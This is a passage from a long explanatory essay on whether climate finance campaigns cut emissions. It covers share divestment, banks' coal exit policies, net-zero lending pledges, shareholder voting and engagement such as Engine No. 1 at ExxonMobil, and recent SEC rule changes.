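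They also estimated the implied cost of capital, which doesn't rely on past returns. It is the discount rate at which forecasts of a company's profits would justify its current share price. By this measure, the annual cost of capital was 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher for companies with poor environmental ratings than for those with good ones, and the gap grew after about 2017. An increase of that size could stop the hypothetical mine. But the estimates depend heavily on the profit forecasts, and they don't show why investors wanted a higher return. Investors who expect a carbon tax, for example, will pay less for coal shares even without a campaign.

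There is cleaner evidence that investors' tastes can affect prices. Since 2020 the German government has issued pairs of bonds that are identical except that one funds green spending. Pastor and colleagues found that the green bond always had the lower yield. They also cite a study which found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares earned higher returns than other shares from 1965 to 2006, a period long enough for many surprises to average out. But a widespread, decades-long dislike of tobacco is very different from a campaign that persuades 2 per cent of investors to sell.

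### Can more expensive money make a company dirtier?

Hartzmark and Shue (2024) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that if campaigners do raise a polluter's cost of capital, the company may pollute more for each dollar of sales. A higher cost of capital makes distant income less valuable. This favours running an old plant, which brings in cash immediately, over clean projects, which often need heavy spending now and pay off slowly.

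The mining company might have to choose between two projects. A dirty one earns $8 million a year indefinitely. A clean one earns $5 million next year, and its income then grows by 3 per cent a year. To value each project, divide next year's income by the cost of capital minus the growth rate:

| Cost of capital | Dirty project | Clean project |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8/0.08 = $100 million | 5/(0.08 − 0.03) = $100 million |
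| 9% | 8/0.09 = $89 million | 5/(0.09 − 0.03) = $83 million |

At 8 per cent the company has no financial reason to prefer either project. At 9 per cent both are worth less, but the clean project loses more value, so the company chooses the dirty one. Something like this happened to the wind developer Ørsted, which cancelled two large projects off New Jersey in late 2023. The head of its American business blamed the rising cost of capital.

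To see whether companies generally behave this way, Hartzmark and Shue studied American-listed companies from 2002 to 2020. They sorted them into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, and the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest. They then measured how a company's emissions changed after its financing became easier or harder. A rising share price is one sign of easier financing, but a price can also rise because investors expect the company to cut its emissions. Hartzmark and Shue therefore repeated the test with the share returns of the rest of the company's industry, which its own plans should hardly affect. They also ran tests using the implied cost of capital, and changes in financing costs that hit companies with heavy debts or high dividends.

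After a 10 per cent return on its shares, a company in the dirtiest fifth cut its emissions by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue. The average company in the cleanest fifth emits only about 5 tons per million dollars in total, and its emissions barely changed. After bad years, the dirtiest companies emitted more per dollar. The changes were larger over longer periods. Hartzmark and Shue kept their conclusion in a 2026 version of the paper.

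They compare Travelers, an insurer that emits about 1 ton per million dollars of revenue, with Martin Marietta, a maker of building materials that emits about 1,000. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, it would achieve as much as Martin Marietta could by cutting its own by 0.1 per cent. Making money cheaper for Travelers therefore does very little for the climate, and making it more expensive for Martin Marietta could do the climate real damage.

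The damage depends on whether one counts emissions per dollar of revenue or in total. The dirtiest fifth of companies emit roughly 1,300 tons per million dollars of revenue, so a rise of 8 tons is about 0.6 per cent. If the same bad year cut a company's sales by more than that, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a dirty company and eventually close it. Their result matters most to investors who want the same amount of cement made more cleanly, or who expect a competitor to make whatever the dirty company stops making.

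They also assume that companies respond to divestment as they do to any other change in financing, but a company that knows why investors left might clean up to win them back. And their argument is hard to combine with Berk and van Binsbergen's into a stronger case against divestment, because if selling shares raises the cost of capital by less than half a basis point, it can't make companies much dirtier either.

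### Rewarding the better companies

An investor who refuses to buy shares in any coal company gives none of them a reason to improve, because the investor would still exclude a company that became cleaner. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, compare this policy with "tilting", in which the investor holds less of a dirty industry overall but will buy shares in the companies that behave best. Edmans and colleagues liken excluding the whole industry to offering an executive a bonus that can't be earned, which won't change what the executive does.

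Tilting has a drawback that exclusion avoids, because buying shares in a cleaner coal company helps it expand. If the company would clean up very little in return, the investor may do more good by not buying its shares. In an earlier version of the model, Edmans and colleagues found that tilting compares better with exclusion when other traders are ready to buy underpriced shares, because those traders weaken the punishment for excluded companies.

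The offer also has to be believable. Suppose a pension fund promises to buy the mining company's shares if it captures the methane leaking from its mines. Once the company has paid for the equipment, a fund that detests coal will still be tempted not to buy the shares, and a manager who foresees this won't spend the money. In the current version of the model, companies therefore reform only when the investor cares a moderate amount about the harm. Better disclosure can also discourage reform. If the market can see exactly what the equipment cost, the share price falls to reflect it, and a manager who worries about the share price has less reason to buy the equipment.

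These results come from a theoretical model, and few funds have tried the policy properly. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds invest relatively little in dirty industries, even in their cleanest companies. The funds reward companies for percentage cuts in emissions, so most of the reward goes to companies like Travelers that had hardly any emissions to begin with.

Even a better-designed reward would depend on how far investors can move a share price. If cleaning up won back investors who hold 2 per cent of the wealth, the mining company would save about $22,000 a year according to Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, or $1 million if prices respond one for one. Cheaper equity alone would not justify installing methane equipment that costs more to run than the company would save.

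## What happens when banks stop lending?

When a bank refuses to renew a loan, the company has to repay the money and borrow it somewhere else, whereas an investor who sells the company's shares leaves it with as much money as before. New banks are also harder to find than new shareholders, because a lender learns over many years how reliable a coal company is, and a new bank starts without that knowledge.

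Suppose the mining company in the earlier example can borrow only $250 million of the $500 million it wanted, and asks its shareholders for the rest. If they still expect a 10 per cent return, the company's cost of capital rises from 8 to 9 per cent and the mine is no longer worth building. Shareholders might accept a lower return, because a company with less debt is safer to own, and the rise would then be smaller. It could still be far larger than the half a basis point that Berk and van Binsbergen expect when investors holding 2 per cent of wealth sell their shares.

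The best evidence that lenders can have this kind of effect comes from coal. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025) found that coal companies whose banks adopted strict exit policies borrowed less and closed power stations sooner than those whose banks did not. Other studies of similar pledges have found almost no effect.

### Scoring the policies

Very few banks stop funding coal entirely. Their policies contain many exceptions, so the number of banks with a policy is a poor measure of how much money they will refuse to lend. In a January 2024 draft, Green and Vallee describe collecting 126 policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021, and rewriting each as a set of logical rules. They then tested every policy against 14 hypothetical loans, which differed in whether they funded mines or power stations, went to new or existing customers, and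 paid for a single project or the company's general use. They measured a policy's strength as the fraction of the 14 loans that it rules out.

The Japanese bank MUFG refuses to fund new coal-fired power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. That rules out two of the 14 loans, for a score of 0.14. Even this is slightly too high, because the scoring ignores the bank's right to make exceptions. Barclays scores 0.93. It refuses project loans for new or larger power stations and for mines that produce thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. It is also phasing out general finance for companies that rely on thermal coal, starting in 2020 with those that earn more than half their revenue from it and extending to those that earn more than 10 per cent in 2030.

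The next table gives the share of banks with coal policies that refuse various loans to existing customers.

| Loan to an existing customer | Refused in 2020 | Refused once policies take full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Project loan for a new coal power station | 69% | 93% |
| Project loan to expand a coal power station | 46% | 69% |
| Project loan for a new coal mine | 30% | 43% |
| General loan to a power company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 19% | 34% |
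| General loan to a mining company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 15% | 30% |

The last two rows show a serious gap. A company that cannot get a loan for a new mine may be able to take out a general loan from the same bank and spend it on the mine.

### How old loans reveal cause and effect

A bank may lend less to coal companies because it refuses them loans, or because the companies are in decline and want fewer. Green and Vallee separate the two explanations by comparing different banks' lending to the same company in the same year. A company that simply wanted less money should borrow less from all of its banks. They found that companies borrowed significantly less from the banks with strong policies. In slides from September 2024, they estimate that a bank arranged about a quarter less coal debt once it had a policy. The banks acted on their pledges, so the pressure passed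 the first step of the four-step test.

To find out whether companies could replace the money, Green and Vallee measured each company's exposure to exit policies:

exposure = sum over all banks of (bank's share of the company's borrowing in 2009–2013 × strength of the bank's policy this year)

A company that had raised 80 per cent of its debt through Barclays and 20 per cent through MUFG would have an exposure of 0.77 once both policies took full effect. With the shares reversed, its exposure would be 0.30. Companies formed these relationships before the banks had coal policies, so they could not have chosen their banks with the policies in mind. Green and Vallee also compare companies of similar size in the same country, so a national carbon tax, for example, should affect both alike.

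The method would give misleading results if the strictest banks' clients were heading for trouble anyway. Green and Vallee checked for this and found that exposed companies' borrowing had not been growing more slowly before the policies. But the estimate depends heavily on a few banks. The Dutch bank ING accounts for 37 per cent of its statistical weight, although it arranged less than 1 per cent of the coal companies' debt, and ten banks together account for 88 per cent. If ING's clients cut their borrowing for an unrelated reason, the result could change considerably.

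### What happened to the coal companies

The 486 companies in the sample produce about three-quarters of the world's coal and own a similar share of its coal power capacity. In Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft, one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between companies, reduced a company's yearly debt issuance by 20 per cent. In their September slides, the reduction was about 15 per cent, or 18 per cent when they compared companies of similar size in the same country. Small companies, and those that depended most on coal, cut their borrowing by about a third.

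Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that the company's banks supported it very well. By 2023 he was complaining that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

Green and Vallee found no clear sign that companies made up the loss by borrowing from banks without coal policies or by issuing shares. Their slides show a rise of about 8 per cent in debt from non-bank lenders, but it is only weakly significant. They also describe the American miner CONSOL Energy's renewal of a $400 million credit line. Nine lenders, including Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, withdrew about $280 million. Smaller banks, such as City National Bank of West Virginia, replaced about half of that, leaving CONSOL with $260 million.

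Exposed companies also shrank, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated fall in a company's total assets from one standard deviation more exposure was 7 per cent in the January draft and 22 per cent in the September slides.

The most important result is that after 2015, one standard deviation more exposure made an owner's coal plants 41 per cent more likely to close in any given year. That would raise a 2 per cent yearly chance of closing to 2.8 per cent. There was no such link before 2015. Green and Vallee also obtained emissions records for 396 plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia. More exposure lowered yearly emissions by about 8.5 per cent of their 2014 level, partly because plants closed and partly because those still open emitted less.

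The link between reduced borrowing and closures is the weakest part of this chain. New borrowing fell mainly among miners, and the fall for power companies was too small to distinguish from zero, yet the closures were of power stations. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies kept borrowing to build cleaner plants, which most exit policies allow. But they also find that power companies' total long-term debt fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If the explanation is right, some coal plants closed because their owners could borrow to build cleaner ones, an alternative that coal miners may not have.

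### Where the gigaton comes from

The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that exit policies prevented 0.62 gigatons (620 million tons) of greenhouse gas emissions from coal power stations between 2015 and 2021. The January 2024 draft put the figure at one gigaton, as much as 20 million petrol cars emit in their lifetimes.

Both figures come from a model, because avoided emissions can't be observed. In the draft, Green and Vallee first use historical closures to estimate how likely a plant is to shut at each age. They calculate that bank policies made the average plant 20 per cent more likely to close each year, after allowing for plants whose owners had no exposure. To model closures without the policies, they divide each plant's chance of closing by 1.2. They then multiply each plant's chance of still running by its yearly emissions and add up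 the results.

A hypothetical plant emits 4 million tons a year and has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year with the policies, or 2.5 per cent without them. After seven years, the chance that it is still running is 81 per cent with the policies and 84 per cent without them. The expected saving over those seven years is about half a million tons. For two thousand such plants, the expected saving would be about a gigaton.

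The draft's figure ignores any emissions from generating the electricity that replaces a closed plant's output. Green and Vallee say in a footnote that coal plants emit nearly twice as much per unit of electricity as the average source, and that a cautious reader should therefore halve the gigaton figure. The published figure covers emissions from energy production rather than from coal alone, so it may already include some of this correction.

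The model also assumes that nobody builds coal plants beyond those already announced. If bank policies in Europe lead a manufacturer to move to a country that builds a new coal plant to supply it, the model counts the drop in emissions but not the new plant's emissions. Two other assumptions make the estimate too low. Green and Vallee leave out the emissions that plants avoid by running less, and they treat every plant they could not link to a borrower in their sample as unaffected.

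Statistical uncertainty matters at least as much as any of these choices. The estimated 41 per cent increase in closures has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 86 per cent, and the estimate of avoided emissions would rise or fall roughly in proportion. It is reasonable to conclude that the policies closed some plants early, but not to rely on a precise figure for avoided emissions.

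Even the full gigaton is small compared with coal power's emissions. Coal power stations emit around 10 gigatons a year, so 0.62 gigatons over seven years would be slightly less than 1 per cent of the total. The draft projects that current policies would save 15 gigatons by 2050, and that policies covering every coal plant in the world would save 54. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a saving of 126 gigatons from coal power. In a post for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, Vallee himself wrote that the effects are too small for private action alone to deal with climate change.

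### Pledges that changed less

Other attempts to restrict lending have failed at every step of the four-step test except the third, and two of them failed at the first. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied banks' policies against mountaintop-removal mining, in which companies blast away the top of a mountain to reach the coal. It examined loans from the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry between 2000 and 2020. On average, the banks that announced policies did not lend significantly less to these miners or offer them worse terms, and the policies did not reduce the mining. Large banks and banks under media pressure were somewhat more likely to cut their lending.

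These policies were much narrower than the ones that worked. Wells Fargo's policy, as Green and Vallee encode it, bans only mountaintop-removal projects and would rule out none of their 14 loans.

Net-zero pledges have the opposite weakness. They cover almost everything a bank does but don't say which loans it must refuse. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's records of nearly all company loans in the euro area to study European banks that joined the Net Zero Banking Alliance. These banks promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. They did not cut lending to the industries they had chosen as priorities any more than other banks, and the data rule out a difference of more than 2.6 per cent. Nor did they charge polluters higher interest rates or lend more to renewable power projects.

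Sastry and colleagues also tested whether the banks had kept lending in order to influence their clients. Companies that depended on these banks were no more likely to set targets for cutting emissions, and their verified emissions did not fall. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the European Central Bank, Sastry and colleagues had reported that banks did reduce credit to the industries they had targeted. In both versions, joining improved a bank's ESG rating.

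Operation Choke Point failed at the second step, replacement. In this campaign, which began in 2013, the United States Department of Justice pressed banks to stop serving payday lenders and other businesses that it associated with fraud. According to Green and Vallee, *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and colleagues, 2023) found that affected borrowers fully replaced the lost credit, which was possible because the operation reached only a small group of banks. The borrowers found other lenders even though a government that can threaten prosecution has far more power over a bank than a student campaign does.

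The most surprising failure came at the last step. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (2024, revised August 2026), Kacperczyk and Peydró studied 27 banks that made early climate commitments through the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' emission targets. Like Green and Vallee, they used past lending relationships to identify the companies a bank's decision would affect. Their sample covers 2,216 companies in many industries from 2013 to 2018.

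When a company's bank made a commitment, each additional standard deviation of emissions reduced the company's total debt by 5.5 per cent and its bank debt by 10.4 per cent. Other banks did not fully replace the loans. The committed banks mostly refused to join a loan rather than lending a smaller amount, and interest costs rose only slightly. High-emission companies then invested less and shrank.

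But their emissions did not fall. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that these companies became more profitable, which suggests that they cancelled slow or less lucrative investments and kept their existing operations running. Hartzmark and Shue would predict something similar when a dirty company's money becomes scarce. The companies' environmental ratings also improved, mainly because they disclosed more, but this apparently did not persuade the banks, which kept cutting their credit.

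These results are less firm than they look. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compare only companies in the same narrow industry, the fall in total debt is about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The data also end three years after the first commitments, and a cement maker may need longer to replace a kiln. Still, the contrast with coal makes sense. A bank can meet a general commitment by moving its lending towards clean companies without making anyone close a dirty plant, while a coal policy applies to the dirty plant directly. Green and Vallee found that the same general commitments did not explain the fall in coal companies' borrowing.

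Leakage can also defeat a campaign at the last step, when companies sell their polluting plants. Duchin, Gao and Xu studied companies that did so because of environmental concerns in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2022). Green and Vallee report that pollution did not change under the new owners, and Sastry and colleagues add that the sellers were rewarded with better ESG ratings. This leakage may be less of a problem for American coal power, because Andonov and Rauh (also cited by Green and Vallee) found that private, institutional and foreign owners held only 11 per cent of its capacity.

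### Pressure or fear of loss?

The campaign against apartheid in South Africa used both share sales and loan refusals, which had very different effects. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan studied the share boycott in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999). Green and Vallee describe the measured effect on the targeted companies' value as negligible.

The banks had far more influence because South African borrowers relied on short-term foreign loans, which they expected to keep renewing. In July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in response to unrest. Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing its loans, and other banks did the same. South Africa's currency fell sharply, and at the start of September the government suspended repayments on about $14 billion, more than half of the country's foreign debt. This became known as the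 debt standstill.

Churches and students had been pressing banks to leave South Africa for years, but Chase also had a commercial reason to go, because a country in turmoil might not repay its loans. This fear spreads quickly when loans are short-term, since a bank that expects others to leave will want its money back first, whatever it thinks of the borrower. Campaigners may have added to the fear by making economic sanctions more likely, so it is hard to separate the banks' commercial motives from the political pressure on them. It is also hard to say how much the debt crisis did to end apartheid, which lasted into the 1990s while sanctions and resistance at home continued.

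Political pressure seems to explain more of the banks' retreat from coal. Green and Vallee found that large banks, European banks and banks with high environmental ratings adopted the strongest policies. In their 2024 draft, a bank's earlier coal lending did not predict its policy, but in their 2023 version, *Can Finance Save the World?*, banks with more coal loans adopted fewer and weaker policies. Haushalter and colleagues conclude in *Can Banks Save Mountains?* that banks announced their policies on mountaintop-removal mining under pressure and to improve their green credentials.

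Kacperczyk and Peydró looked more directly for signs that banks feared climate losses. The length of loans to polluters did not change, although worried banks should prefer shorter loans, since most of the danger lies years ahead. Banks that had lent more to polluters were also no more likely to make a commitment. Fear did play some part, however, because the fall in debt shrinks from 5.5 to 3.8 per cent after allowing for each company's risk of default. Kacperczyk and Peydró also accept that committed banks may have been quicker to see that future climate laws could make coal assets worthless.

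Some banks openly gave commercial reasons. In its coal policy, which Green and Vallee reproduce in their slides, Wells Fargo mentions that an index of American coal shares fell by more than 90 per cent between 2011 and 2017.

How easily a borrower can replace a bank that stops lending depends partly on why the bank stopped. If the bank expects a default, other banks have the same reason to refuse. If it wants to avoid embarrassment, a bank that cares less about its reputation can take over a profitable customer. Campaigners who rely on embarrassment therefore need to persuade most lenders, while a credible threat of losses can deter other banks without any campaigning.

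### When refusing loans works

Green and Vallee argue that bank policies should be precise and easy to verify, and that they will work only in certain industries. Taken with the less successful cases, their results point to four conditions:

1. The company depends on debt. Coal mines and power stations cost a great deal to build and take decades to pay for themselves, and banks often fund them through loans for a single project. A company with large retained profits can ignore its bank.
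2. Most of its lenders take part. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously supplied 60 per cent of the industry's debt.
3. It has few substitutes for them. Small companies find it harder to raise money elsewhere, which is probably why they lost the most credit.
4. Its output is sensitive to funding. An ageing power station that needs expensive repairs may close if nobody will lend, but a mine that already earns more than it costs to run can keep digging.

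Few activities meet all four conditions, and banks have tried to restrict even fewer. Sixty-five large banks supplied $7.9 trillion to fossil fuel companies between 2015 and 2024, according to a campaign report that Kacperczyk and Peydró cite. Even coal is only partly covered. Insurance Journal's *Coal Loophole Undermines Bank Pledges to Cut Fossil Fuel Funding* (2025) cites figures from Reclaim Finance, a French campaign group, showing that about 150 of the world's largest financial companies restrict thermal coal but only 13 restrict the coal used to make steel. Companies that mine coal for steel also need money for shafts and machinery, but they can still seek it from many banks.

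## Can shareholders change an oil company from the inside?

A profitable oil company can drill with its own money, so banks that refuse to lend and investors who sell their shares have little effect on it. But its shareholders elect the board, and a majority of them could in principle make the company pollute less. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues that "voice" (voting or pressing managers for change) usually works better than "exit" (selling shares or boycotting products). It concludes that if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, voting produces the best result for society, while selling usually does not.

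### Why voting can beat selling

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate the argument with a decision the chemical company DuPont made in 1984. DuPont chose to pollute the Ohio River with a toxic substance called PFOA, doing about $350 million of harm, when it could have incinerated the PFOA for $19 million.

Suppose the shareholders had voted on the incinerator. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company would vote for it if

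λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

Here h is the harm, d is the cost of preventing it, and λ is the weight the investor puts on other people's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as their own). The right-hand side is the investor's own share of the cost. The term in brackets is everyone else's gain minus what the other shareholders pay.

| Shareholder | Own cost | Gain to everyone else | λ needed to vote yes |
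|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | $19 million | $350 million | 0.054 |
| Owner of 20 per cent | $3.8 million | $335 million | 0.011 |
| Small investor with $500,000 spread across the stock market | $0.19 | $331 million | Less than a billionth |

The Bronfman family owned about 20 per cent of DuPont at the time, although Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family was involved in the decision. Small, diversified shareholders are the most willing to prevent the harm because doing so costs them almost nothing. Unlike the universal owner, who counts only damage to its own portfolio, they also give some weight to people who own no shares.

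If a majority of shareholders votes for a clean-up, they all pay for it, as with a tax. An investor who sells bears the loss of a dirty company's higher profits alone, and less scrupulous investors buy the shares. If 10 per cent of investors will hold only clean companies, fewer than 10 per cent of companies clean up. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors had a λ of at least 0.04. Divestment can also push companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent. It does better than voting only when most shareholders are completely selfish and would vote against the clean-up.

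### Where the argument breaks down

The result depends on shareholders being diversified, but many companies have one dominant owner. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), Broccardo and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, cites Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, and the privately held Koch Industries.

It also depends on shareholders voting for the result they want and weighing both the cost and the harm, as Broccardo and colleagues assume. In practice, fund managers cast most of the votes, and they may not know or share their clients' views. Someone also has to pay to put the question on the ballot. If that cost $1 million in the DuPont case, only investors with a λ above 0.003 would put money into a fund to do it.

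The vote must also bind the company, and most American shareholder proposals are only requests. A takeover could reverse even a binding vote. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it pollutes and $81 million after its shareholders vote to clean it up. A bidder could offer $90 million, reverse the decision and make $10 million. Each small shareholder would be tempted to accept, because refusing alone would not stop the takeover. American companies can now block most hostile bids, which reduces this danger.

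The assumption that fits an oil company least well is that a clean firm produces as much as a dirty one. Exxon could stop its methane leaks and still sell the same amount of oil. But most of the damage comes from customers burning that oil, and to prevent it Exxon would have to sell less.

### Paying a company to run cleaner

An investor can also offer a company money to change. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, study a fund that does this in a market where other investors will finance anything profitable. They show that the fund must be willing to lose money to change what a company does.

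Suppose capturing the methane from the hypothetical mining company's new mine would cost $10 million more than the gas is worth, but would prevent $40 million of harm. The fund could pay the company $10 million more than market value for a green bond, on condition that the company captures the gas. Ordinary investors would finance the rest of the mine on normal terms. The fund would prevent $4 of harm for every dollar it gave up.

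If the company was going to capture the methane anyway, the same $10 million would achieve nothing. A fund that considers only its own portfolio's emissions also changes nothing, because it buys companies that are already clean. Oehmke and Opp therefore rank investments by their benefit, including avoided pollution, per dollar of the fund's capital, so a very dirty company can be one of the best choices.

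At a large oil company this could be very expensive. In its December 2023 plan, ExxonMobil expected average returns of about 30 per cent on its investments. To persuade the company to put $1 billion into a low-carbon project returning 10 per cent instead, a fund would have to make up about $200 million a year. Investors would also rather let someone else bear that loss. Oehmke and Opp suggest that state-owned funds could solve this problem by investing on behalf of all citizens, and that some savers will accept lower returns for the satisfaction of doing their part.

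### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, led the best-known attempt to change an oil company from within. It nominated four candidates for the 12-seat board against management's wishes, and shareholders elected three of them on 26 May 2021 (Van Wert, 2021, *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*). The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute lists BlackRock, New York State's pension fund and two Californian pension funds among the supporters.

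Engine No. 1 won these votes with a largely financial argument. It wanted major changes to Exxon's strategy and capital spending, and directors who understood energy and climate risk. Gosling's *Divestment and Engagement in the Context of Climate Change*, a review for the British pension pool Border to Coast, points out that nobody suggested the new directors would undermine Exxon's business for the sake of the environment.

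When Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer, the three directors went along with it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't*. A spokesman for Engine No. 1 said the world needed oil and gas in the short term. The head of the shareholder group As You Sow said the fund had made no "discernible difference" to how Exxon was addressing climate change, which Engine No. 1 disputed.

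Exxon's output rose from 3.78 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in the first quarter of 2024 to 4.55 million a year later, according to ExxonMobil (2025). Much of that 20 per cent increase came from Pioneer's wells, which would have produced oil under their old owner too. But S&P Global reports that Exxon aims to raise output further, to 5.5 million barrels a day by 2030, and that its new low-carbon spending will depend on opportunities, government support and returns.

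Exxon raised its low-carbon budget by $3 billion to more than $20 billion in the 2023 plan, and to about $30 billion the next year. It then cut the budget back to about $20 billion for 2025 to 2030, as the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Exxon Eases Up on Low-Carbon Push* reported. The 2023 plan also included $20 billion a year for share buybacks.

Exxon has become somewhat cleaner per barrel. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Exxon Mobil* (2023) found that emissions from its operations and purchased energy fell by 9 per cent per unit between 2019 and 2022, and S&P Global says Exxon expects to meet all its 2030 intensity goals by 2026. But a company that cut its emissions per barrel by 9 per cent and produced 20 per cent more would emit about 9 per cent more in total. In 2023 Exxon had no target for the emissions from the fuel it sells.

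Exxon might have invested even more in oil without the new directors. We can't know, especially since oil prices rose sharply after the vote. Still, the campaign replaced a quarter of the board without turning the company away from oil and gas.

### Do companies pollute less after investors engage?

Larger studies can compare companies that investors pressed with similar companies they did not press. Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, grew from 225 members in 2017 to more than 700 in 2023. By then its members held an average of 19.5 per cent of the shares in the companies it targeted.

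*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compares the companies an investor coalition targeted with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the campaign began. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition. The coalition took its first 100 targets from a ranking of estimated emissions, so it could not have favoured companies that were about to improve, but it then picked 61 more by hand.

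He used a language model to measure how much of each annual report dealt with climate, for 425 companies from 2014 to 2022. For 226 companies he measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a ton of steel, including emissions from customers' use of the product where these were important. The campaign had no detectable effect on either measure. Companies did set more ambitious targets for 2035 and 2050, but not for 2025. Targets for 2050 improved nearly three times as much among the hand-picked companies, which investors may have chosen because they expected those companies to agree.

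*Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2025) studied BlackRock, which held nearly 7,000 climate discussions with companies between 2020 and 2024. It compared companies BlackRock engaged with in 2020 and 2021 with others, and found somewhat larger effects.

| Outcome | Climate Action 100+ (Hastreiter) | BlackRock (Derrien and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the climate questionnaire of CDP, a disclosure platform | No significant change | 20 percentage points more likely |
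| Climate targets | More ambitious for 2035 and 2050, but not 2025 | 4.4 points more likely to commit to a science-based target |
| Emissions relative to output or sales | No significant change | Down by about a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Total emissions | Not measured | No evidence of a fall |

The two sets of results on emissions are fairly close. A reduction as small as the one Derrien and colleagues found would be hard to detect in Hastreiter's sample. BlackRock chose which companies to engage, so some of them may already have been improving. But Derrien and colleagues found that discussions about social issues were not followed by the same climate improvements, which is evidence that the climate discussions had a real effect.

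A more encouraging study of Climate Action 100+, by Kevin Chuah of the University of Pennsylvania, found that engagement reduced emissions intensity, especially in countries with strong climate policies, according to the Investor Group on Climate Change's *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*. Hastreiter objects that the 2025 version of the study relied on emissions relative to financial measures. When energy prices jumped in 2022, for example, oil companies' emissions per dollar of revenue fell even though their total emissions rose. Hastreiter also objects that this version compared the targeted companies with others that may have found it easier to cut emissions, and that it left out emissions from products in use, which Chuah's later results include.

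Hastreiter's emissions data end in 2022, and the coalition did not explicitly ask for actual reductions until 2023. He told IPE, a pensions magazine, that his research doesn't show that collective engagement is ineffective. The new targets may eventually lead to cuts, but Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence that companies reduced their emissions quickly or by much after making net-zero commitments.

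Investors get results when they ask for changes that companies can afford. Derrien and colleagues cite a field experiment by Heeb and Kölbel in which an investor wrote to a random sample of 300 companies asking them to adopt science-based targets, and companies responded. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual plants in which companies cut toxic releases and greenhouse gases after environmental investors filed proposals. Gosling's review for Border to Coast puts the success rate of environmental engagements at 10 to 50 per cent, but a "success" is often only a disclosure or a promise. He found no systematic evidence that investors had persuaded companies to take strong climate action against their own long-term financial interests.

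One of his examples is closer to catastrophic risk. The Church of England led a campaign to make mining companies improve the safety of their tailings dams, which hold back mining waste and can kill many people when they fail. A mining company can afford safer dams and keep mining. Shareholders might similarly ask an oil company to fix methane leaks, which Gosling considers more realistic than asking it to produce less oil.

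Investors also need a way to pressure the people in charge. In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) found that engagement by American mutual funds worked particularly well when directors were up for re-election. BlackRock usually supported the directors of companies it engaged, but Derrien and colleagues found that it repeated its requests and voted against more directors when companies failed to act.

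### A narrower route in the United States

American regulators have made this kind of pressure harder to apply. Under Rule 14a-8, shareholders can generally have a proposal printed in the documents a company sends out before its annual meeting. A company that wanted to leave one out normally asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, whether they agreed that it had legal grounds.

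In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, in a federal court in Texas over their proposal for faster emission cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This, a Dutch group, because the court had no jurisdiction over it. He dismissed the claim against Arjuna after it promised not to file similar proposals. Exxon never won a ruling on the proposal itself, but small investors learned that they could be sued for filing one.

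*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) describes two changes that the SEC's staff made in February 2025. The staff withdrew guidance that had favoured shareholders who file proposals, and cast doubt on whether a large investor that presses a company's managers for change can still call itself passive. Investors that lose this status must file a more demanding disclosure form, and many index fund managers changed how they deal with companies. A fund manager like BlackRock gets much of its influence from the threat to vote against directors, and making that threat could end its passive status.

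On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving views on nearly all requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2026 season. They blamed a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. Companies still had to give notice, but could now leave out a proposal without the staff's agreement. Zepralka and colleagues found that companies did not exclude proposals at a much higher rate, partly because they feared shareholders would sue.

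Shareholders filed about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. Environmental proposals fell from 182 in 2024 to 97 in 2026, and none won a majority in 2025 or in the 2026 votes held by early June. In 2021, a fifth of environmental and social proposals passed, according to Broccardo and colleagues. The decline began before the staff withdrew, and Zepralka and colleagues attribute it partly to the political turn against climate measures.

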